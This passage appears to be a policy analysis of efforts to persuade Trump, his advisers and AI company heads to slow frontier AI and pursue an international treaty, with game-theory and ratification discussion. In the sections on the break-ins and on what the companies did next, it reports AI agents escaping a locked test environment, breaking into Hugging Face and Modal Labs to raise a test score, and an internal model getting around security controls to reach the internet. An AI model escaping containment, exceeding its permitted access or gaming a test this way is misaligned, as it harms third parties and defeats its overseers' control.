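One critic responded online to Guerreschi's appeal for funds, arguing from Trump's record of rejecting treaties that he will reject more. The critic also said that people committed to rapid development pay for access to AI policy under Trump, and that a coalition without money cannot outbid them. The coalition had argued that Trump's low approval rating, around 36%, gave him a reason to want a dramatic achievement. The critic compared this to expecting a gambler deep in debt to start betting wisely because he needs a win, and thought it would be better to help remove Trump from office.

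Guerreschi answered that Trump is far less likely to be removed than persuaded, and that removing him would put Vance in charge, and the coalition is already trying to persuade Vance. He added that vanity or self-interest could lead Trump to back the same treaty even if he doesn't share the coalition's fears, and that low ratings would make him more open to a good plan from people he trusts.

This is a good answer to the proposal to remove Trump, but removing him and persuading him could both be very unlikely. The Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections was a small test of the argument about ratings. Three days after the vote, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", meaning AI in general, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. The defeat did not change his mind immediately, but a few days is too short to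 rule out a later change.

A friendlier commenter, who planned to donate, worried that people in AI safety tend to be too odd and too badly connected for this job. Guerreschi replied that he grew up among very wealthy families in Italy, had lived in Miami and had friends in Palm Beach, near Mar-a-Lago. He also said that the coalition needs to win over only two of its targets, Hassabis and Amodei, who could help convince the rest.

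### The order that Trump scrapped and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software. This alarmed White House officials, and a team worked with industry executives on an executive order. Early versions would have required companies to share their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. Under the version ready for signature on 21 May, companies could choose to give federal agencies access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, so the agencies could test them for dangerous capabilities.

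The White House called off the ceremony roughly three hbefore it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in, according to Lawfare. David Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his job as the president's AI and crypto "czar" in March but still co-chaired a White House advisory council on technology. Officials had shown him the draft order, and he had indicated that he could accept it. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that he changed his mind late the night before, worrying that the voluntary reviews would become mandatory in practice and that a later administration would abuse them. He did not tell White House staff that he was going to call. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley,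 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Sacks's role is fairly well established. Several news organisations reported the call, and *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, told others it had changed the president's mind. The roles of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, are less certain. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, gives Zuckerberg a key role alongside Sacks, and The Decoder places both men's calls before the cancellation. But a Washington Post source said that they spoke to Trump after he had decided to postpone, according to enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Post's account in Greek. Musk also said that the decision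 came first, and that he didn't know what was in the order. If reporters with sources in the room cannot settle who persuaded the president, a campaign will find it very hard to prove that he would have decided differently without it.

Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had not expected the cancellation and were unhappy about it. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system. The two pressed Trump to reconsider, and on 2 June he signed a scaled-back order under which companies would give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, a third of the original period (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

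The order's terms were weak, but it had some effect. Within weeks the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then behaved as though the reviews were compulsory. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the government had reviewed leading models from both companies and from Google. Wiles and Bessent's influence is therefore the best evidence that someone can move Trump towards oversight. But they persuaded him to accept only a voluntary review, and they had the standing of a chief of staff and a Treasury Secretary.

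### The regulator that stalled

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, then went further and suggested an industry-funded body to set AI safety standards, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Bessent helped develop a plan along these lines, many executives supported it, and by August officials were circulating a draft executive order, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

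In mid-August Trump spoke with Zuckerberg about the plan, at Trump's suggestion. Zuckerberg opposed it and said anyone appointed to regulate AI should share the president's relaxed approach. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of Politico's reporting, adds that Sacks offered a looser alternative, a voluntary association like the one that represents American film studios. Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, raised objections with Trump separately. The three executives worried about who would run the new body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set up the body.

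This result casts some doubt on the coalition's plan. Hassabis already supported oversight, had taken a proposal to the White House and had the Treasury Secretary working on a similar one. In September, Amodei publicly called for regulation to slow all the American frontier companies. Guerreschi regarded these two men as sufficient. Both were arguing for limits on AI, though not for his treaty, and they did not persuade Musk, another of his targets.

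They may even have made Vance more suspicious. He told reporters in September that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". A company head who asks for regulation can seem to want protection from smaller rivals, so an official may discount the message.

### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg's greatest success began a few weeks later at the state dinner for Xi in late September, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and talked with him about AI regulation. Johnson had helped set up a meeting between Trump and the heads of AI companies. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then suggested to Huang that the leading companies agree on a set of principles before they next saw Trump. Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other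 executives, and Huang helped persuade them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, within about a week of the dinner. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch but did not sign.

The account of Zuckerberg's role comes from several unnamed people. Gold (2026) first reported it for the news site Semafor in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

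The accord is one page long. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises four layers of checks on its advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and stop them from getting into other systems.
2. An internal team tests whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor assesses the safeguards.
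4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings.

The agreement has no legal force and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It had no timetable until administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under the resulting timetable, the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

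These are real commitments, but they don't limit how powerful a model a company may build, and the companies choose their own auditors. Zuckerberg had helped stop a regulator in August, and in September he supplied a milder replacement. Without the accord, Trump might have accepted something stricter, or nothing at all. The accord's text allows for governments to turn its measures into law later, and supporters of regulation could hold the companies to that.

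### What the successful persuaders had

Sacks, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk could all speak to the president directly and at short notice. Such access takes years or a lot of money to get. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him, and Huang has contributed to the new White House ballroom. Meta employs Dina Powell McCormick, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and was close to his daughter and son-in-law. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* describes how she spent a year charming and wearing down officials in Washington for the company. A coalition that spends about $7,500 a month cannot buy similar access, and a channel to an adviser is a poor substitute for it.

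Access alone doesn't explain the results, though. Wiles and Bessent worked in the administration, and Sacks still beat them in May. His argument, that rules would help China catch up, was one Trump already believed. His opponents had to change Trump's mind, and by September Trump's aides had had little luck convincing him that AI has significant downsides. Treaty campaigners would be trying to persuade a president who, when asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, replied, "No, I don't have any."

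Timing also helped Sacks. Officials had spent months on the order, and he stopped it with a phone call on the last morning, when nobody had time to answer him. It is much easier to talk a leader out of signing something than into it, since doing nothing needs no draft and no agreement between departments. Opponents of a treaty could make such calls for years, during negotiation, signing and ratification. Wiles and Bessent recovered part of their order in twelve days because they were still at work in the White House the next morning. A campaign would need allies like them, who stay close to the president and are ready to argue back, because visitors on a tour could not do this.

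That makes it very important to know who is in the circle, and the coalition's map of it looks incomplete. Wiles, Bessent, Zuckerberg and Huang are not named in its updates to donors, although the lists of profiles were partial. Sacks was on the list in early January but not among the twelve people to whom Guerreschi sought introductions later that month. These omissions are understandable if the coalition was looking for likely supporters, but a campaign also has to know who will oppose it, what they will say and when they are likely to call the leader.

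Maps of this kind also go out of date quickly. By October Jay Clayton had Gabbard's old job as Director of National Intelligence, and Trump had put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The midterms then made closeness to Trump less of an advantage. Days later the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). Some people at Meta began to ask whether Powell McCormick's efforts had leaned too far towards the Republicans.

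Clayton's group has 120 days, which would end around the start of February 2027 if they began when Trump announced the group. Sacks is still urging restraint, while Bessent and Wiles favour some oversight. Scott Kupor, the group's co-chair, has argued that rigid rules would soon be obsolete, and he planned to begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. The financial industry may be the most useful of these to campaigners, because Bessent became the leading advocate of oversight out of fear for the banks. A bank's chief executive can raise that fear with him without mentioning extinction.

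## Moving the heads of AI companies

Campaigners try to persuade Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and the other heads of frontier AI companies because these executives can reach presidents and ministers. They also run the companies that a treaty would restrain, so unlike advisers, they can slow their own companies' work as well as argue for slowing down.

### What a chief executive can deliver

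The easiest contribution an AI company head can make is a public warning. Officials can dismiss a campaigner as an alarmist more easily than an executive who says his own product is dangerous. Executives can also lobby in private, with access that few campaigners have. Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies before he published his plan for an AI watchdog in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Corporate support has helped a treaty before, when DuPont backed international controls to protect the ozone layer.

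Companies could help with verification too. Treaty inspectors would need to know what a large training run looks like from inside a data centre, which records to ask for, and how someone might disguise the work. The engineers who run the data centres already know this. Finally, a chief executive can make a conditional commitment by telling governments and rivals that the company would accept a limit if it applied to everyone.

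No executive can inspect a Chinese data centre, impose sanctions or bind a competitor, so these tasks fall to states. Even an agreement between American companies to slow down could break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). A board can also replace an executive, and the successor can drop any promise the executive made. A treaty continues to bind a state after a change of government, unless the state formally withdraws.

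### When pausing pays

A simple game shows when persuasion could work. Two companies each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the company thinks its rival will pause with probability p. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so pausing is better when p is greater than 2/3. At a 50% chance the company should race, since racing is worth 2.5 and pausing is worth 2. At 80% it should pause, since pausing is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8.

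In this version neither company wants to cheat on a rival that has stopped, because stopping too is worth 4 and racing is worth only 3. They race only because they don't trust each other. Campaigners can help by persuading each chief executive that the other is sincere, and inspectors can help by confirming it. More competitors make this harder. If a pause fails when any one of four rivals races, and each has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds needed to make pausing the better choice.

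If the 3 becomes a 5, a company racing alone does better than one that pauses with its rival. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every value of p, so even a company that is certain its rival will stop should race. Assurances are useless here, and only a change in the payoffs can help, such as a government fine for racing. A fine of 1.5 would make pausing the better choice once p passes 1/2, and a fine above 2 would make it better for every value of p.

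Game theorists call the first version an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies as being in the second, but which one fits depends partly on what their leaders believe. An executive's payoff for racing alone is whatever he thinks winning is worth. If he expects to control the system he builds, he may put it at 5. If he thinks an uncontrolled system would ruin the winner too, he will put it well below 4. Explaining the danger can therefore change the game without any new law, although each executive must also believe that his rivals understand the danger.

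A conditional commitment removes the risk of ending up with 0, because the company doesn't stop training until the others do. But a rival could keep training in secret and leave the honest companies behind, so the commitment isn't worth much without some form of verification.

### From the extinction statement to the marches

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement contained no request to stop, so signatories could keep building AI without contradicting it. It was most useful to campaigners later, when they could quote it back to the signatories.

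In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and delivered a letter to Amodei asking for an immediate halt. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him on the third day. Sheremet pointed out in his statement that Hassabis had signed the CAIS sentence.

Trazzi made a smaller request than Reichstadter. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would release no new frontier models if rival companies made the same promise, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*. In terms of the game, this was easier to grant because Hassabis would not have to stop alone and risk the 0, as Reichstadter was asking Amodei to do. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded at first.

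Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis gave something like the answer Trazzi wanted. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AI approached human level. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Stop The AI Race, Trazzi's campaign group, reports that Amodei said at Davos he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones involved.

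The group counts Hassabis's answer as a response to its main demand. But he was answering a journalist's hypothetical question, and he promised nothing. He did not say which companies would have to stop, for how long, or who would check. A company head risks little by saying he would support a pause if everyone agreed to it, when nobody expects them to agree.

In February 2026, only weeks after Amodei had sounded sympathetic at Davos, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the abilities of its models, and had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under the rewritten policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.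 The change suggests that Anthropic took the disadvantage of stopping alone seriously.

On 21 March, Stop The AI Race marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, asking each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported that dozens of people took part.

Anthropic came closer to the request in June, in an article on AI systems that help build their successors. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this but is somewhat suspicious of it, since a pause would suit a company already taking in billions of dollars. According to a summary from Fudan University, a pause would require frontier companies in several countries to stop at the same time, with effective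 verification. Anthropic said it would bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss how this might work.

### The break-ins and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

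Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own model training. Altman later told a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

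The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The request is modest, but it concerns the part of a treaty that is most obviously missing, and the signatories would have to build much of that part. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's statement that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future".

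AI Futures had already proposed an international plan, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better. In the game, such rules would change the payoffs for American companies but not for Chinese ones.

Altman and Hassabis had also taken their case to heads of government. A photograph in Nolan's article shows both men with President Trump at the G7, the annual summit of seven large democracies. Such an invitation gives a chief executive an audience that ControlAI spent more than a year trying to reach in Britain alone, though leaders don't have to act on what they hear.

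### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued goals that nobody had set them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

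His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

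The first step is the most useful to a treaty campaign. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The third step is the only one that could lead to a treaty, and also the vaguest. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, and says it does not mean halting training.

He also explained why he had not supported the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023. Researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous AI from the weak models of that time, so they would have had little use for the extra time. He thought that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Critics often ask what a pause would achieve, and his answer is better than most campaigners' because he specifies what work the time is for.

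The other leaders replied, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The companies did not all mean the same thing by a slower pace.

- Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.
- Musk backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed.
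- Hassabis expressed support, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records.
- Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. ETV Bharat (2026) reported this in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Musk's version would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, not on sale to the public, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Zuckerberg's position would let each company decide for itself when to wait, which gives its rivals no assurance and leaves everyone's incentives unchanged.

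On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). The Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, and neither government liked the idea of slowing down. Trump had answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

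Amodei had made the Chinese reaction more likely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Access to chips is the main incentive to join MIRI's draft treaty, and Amodei would deny China that access. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects to Amodei's language as well. He thinks China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger", and would rather begin with what both sides stand to lose. An executive who is right about the risk can still be a poor advocate for a treaty if he frames it as a way to stay ahead of one of the parties.

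### What changed their minds

The strongest evidence suggests that the break-ins moved the executives. Amodei names the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons, and Altman's tone changed after it. The attack also led directly to a halt in training, which no protest or letter had done. The dates support what the executives said, though they have a motive to credit evidence rather than pressure, since they don't want to look as if they gave in to a crowd.

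The break-ins cannot explain everything, though. Hassabis had accepted a conditional pause in principle in January, and Anthropic had proposed a version of one in June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The urgency grew over the summer. In June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and by September Amodei was writing that companies must slow down.

Employees probably had more influence than outside campaigners. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement and linked to it. Altman said the subject had dominated discussions inside OpenAI in the weeks before Amodei's essay. Four days before Amodei published it, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention with posts explaining why he had resigned. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *AI rivals found rare agreement on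 safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) places the executives' agreement directly after his warning.

Employees can also put pressure on a chief executive that a protester can't, because they can leave and are expensive to replace. Amodei describes this pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, this makes racing less attractive without any government action. Yet many employees may have signed the July statement because of the break-ins, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, so the two causes can't be cleanly separated.

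The case that the protesters influenced the company heads is weaker. Their marches and hunger strikes were small, and Amodei had rejected the 2023 pause campaign. They asked for a conditional pause nine months before Anthropic proposed one, but anyone who thinks about the game for long arrives at the same request, and Hassabis said he had wanted cooperation for years. The September essay would probably have appeared without them. They may have influenced some of the employees, whom Trazzi had addressed along with DeepMind's management in 2025, but that would be very hard to trace.

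Trazzi adjusted quickly once the executives started asking for government intervention. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, he announced another San Francisco march, this time from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, and invited company employees to join. He wanted the mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause locally. He was right that governments needed to act next, though a city could hardly stop a company from training models elsewhere.

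### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused training and evaluation for most of its capable models later in September because of another incident. An internal model had got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. OpenAI had now stopped training twice in three months, both times after its own systems had escaped and not because a rival had promised to stop.

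Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares on Nasdaq. Amodei had never promised to stop releases, but customers would have noticed no slowdown.

On 30 November, Amodei announced the first visible delay to Anthropic's development schedule. The company would postpone pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security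 work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller experiments continued.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause is short compared with the year or two Amodei had hoped in September to gain, since it would take almost nine pauses of this length to gain one year.

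Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. The prospectus is also the best reason to believe the delay is real, because a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions in future if they are allowed to publish what they find.

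Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, so investors do not seem to have punished it for slowing down. This is weak evidence, because the company was joining a major stock index at the close of trading and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Still, a short delay may hurt a leading company less than the 0 in the game implies, which would make it easier for others to move first. Slowing down also saves money, because each new generation of models costs more to train.

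Amodei no longer relies on voluntary promises. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote, and the legislation he wants would make embedded evaluators compulsory and limit the pace of development. Every frontier company would have to wait about 60–90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. This fits the second version of the game, in which enforced rules replace trust. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their limits on superintelligence the same day, but did not explain governments' role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

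Critics find even the stronger proposal inadequate or self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to set an example while leading the field encourages its competitors to adopt better safety practices but also to move faster towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up.

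He has accepted that the danger is serious and that governments must act, but not that anyone should prohibit superintelligence, and this is the harder problem for treaty campaigners. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can build it safely.

Campaigners might get further with a narrower request. They could ask Altman and Amodei each to sign a conditional commitment. Each commitment would name the rivals who had to match it, set a date and a capability at which training would stop, and let the embedded evaluators tell the other companies whether training had stopped. Both men have already accepted evaluators and said that the industry needs common rules. They would need a government to assure them that the agreement was legal, and Zuckerberg could still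 refuse to join.

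## From a persuaded leader to a binding agreement

Suppose a campaign succeeds completely with one person, and a president comes to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. A sceptic can grant this and still expect no treaty. If the sceptic is right, targeted persuasion is wasted effort even when it works. The argument has five steps:

1. A government accepts a binding limit only if it expects to be better off with the limit than without it.
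2. It must also be able to catch the other side cheating early enough to respond.
3. The people at home who have to approve the agreement must accept it too.
4. For a treaty on advanced AI, none of these conditions holds at present.
5. Convincing one leader that the danger is real does not create them.

States have sometimes signed treaties whose compliance nobody could verify, including the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But a government that thinks AI will decide who leads the world is unlikely to give up its position without a way to catch cheats. Campaigners mostly dispute the last step, because a leader who changes his mind may also be able to change the other conditions.

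### Two negotiations at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader bargains with a foreign government and with people at home at the same time. The people at home include anyone whose approval the agreement needs, such as a parliament, a ruling party or the army. Putnam calls the set of all agreements they would approve the "win-set". Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

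Inspections could be rated for strictness from 0 (none) to 10 (foreign inspectors in any data centre at any time). If American senators, who distrust China, would reject anything below 6 and the Chinese leadership would refuse anything above 4, no treaty could satisfy both. A convinced American president who would personally settle for 2 could sign a treaty at 4, but the Senate would vote it down. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the leader breaks a promise he meant to keep. A foreign government that expects this has little reason to make concessions.

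Three things could close the gap. The United States could offer China something unrelated to inspections, such as access to chips, so that China would accept 6. Better technology could make a lighter inspection just as reliable, so that the Senate would accept 4. Or senators could come to fear AI so much that they would prefer a weakly verified treaty to none. Briefing legislators therefore complements approaching a president's friends, since legislators may have to approve what the president signs.

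In Putnam's account, the leader also has a veto. If the president prefers no agreement, it doesn't matter how much the two win-sets overlap. Persuading him is therefore necessary, though the sceptic is right that it is not enough.

### The American and Chinese ratifiers

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Democrats will have at least 56 seats from January 2027, so a treaty they all supported would still need up to 11 Republican votes. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48, and the United States has still not ratified it. Trump might win more Republican senators than a Democratic president would, because they could support him without seeming soft on China.

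A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement on his own authority, but his successor can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Both houses of Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need only four Republicans. Congress would probably have to legislate anyway, because a president has limited power to restrict what private companies train.

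Even ratification doesn't guarantee a treaty will last. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and in 2019 Trump withdrew from it without asking the Senate again. Ratification still helps, because leaving a ratified treaty is slower and more conspicuous than dropping a promise that may expire with the president's term.

Senators of both parties would also scrutinize anything China got in return. During Xi's visit in September, the Democrat Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" over trade. The Republican Steve Daines praised the talks but insisted that the United States keep its lead in AI. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* quotes both men. A treaty that gave China chips in exchange for inspections could therefore lose votes among Democrats who support AI safety.

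In China the formal step is easy, since the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and does not defy the party. In practice, a treaty would need the consent of the party leadership, the security services and the military, and outsiders know little about what they would accept. In public, Xi has asked for cooperation on safety but not for a limit on AI's capabilities. He launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 his government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Both emphasise a role for developing countries and oppose barriers to technology. At the White House in September, he said that China and the United States should keep AI "always under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

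Xi's wording may reflect real anxiety. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that his remarks showed growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. But Beijing also dismissed the American companies' proposal to slow down as fearmongering, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A government can want to keep AI under human control and still build it as fast as possible, if it thinks it can do both.

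Chips may also be a weaker incentive than treaty designers hope. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, yet by July very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed the shortage of orders to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. MIRI's draft treaty would let members buy chips under supervision, but China was turning down chips it could have had without foreign inspectors. China might respond differently to an offer of the best chips, since the H200 is Nvidia's second-tier product and China protested when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November.

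### What inspectors could verify today

A government can already find very large data centres in other countries. They take up a lot of land, need new power lines and cooling equipment, and give off heat that satellites can detect. Chipmakers' sales records show roughly how many chips each country has bought legally, and an inspector with access to a declared site could count the chips there.

Nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions for millions of users. Satellites cannot measure the total number of operations in a training run, which is the quantity MIRI's draft would limit. Larger runs are harder to hide, however, because they need more chips and power. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's limit on hidden clusters, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. With cooling and other equipment, they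 would draw around 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, and would be very hard to hide. A run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would need only 1,000 H100s for the same 12 days. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts and fit unnoticed into an ordinary commercial data centre. A treaty that limited only the largest runs would therefore be far easier to verify than the stricter one MIRI wants.

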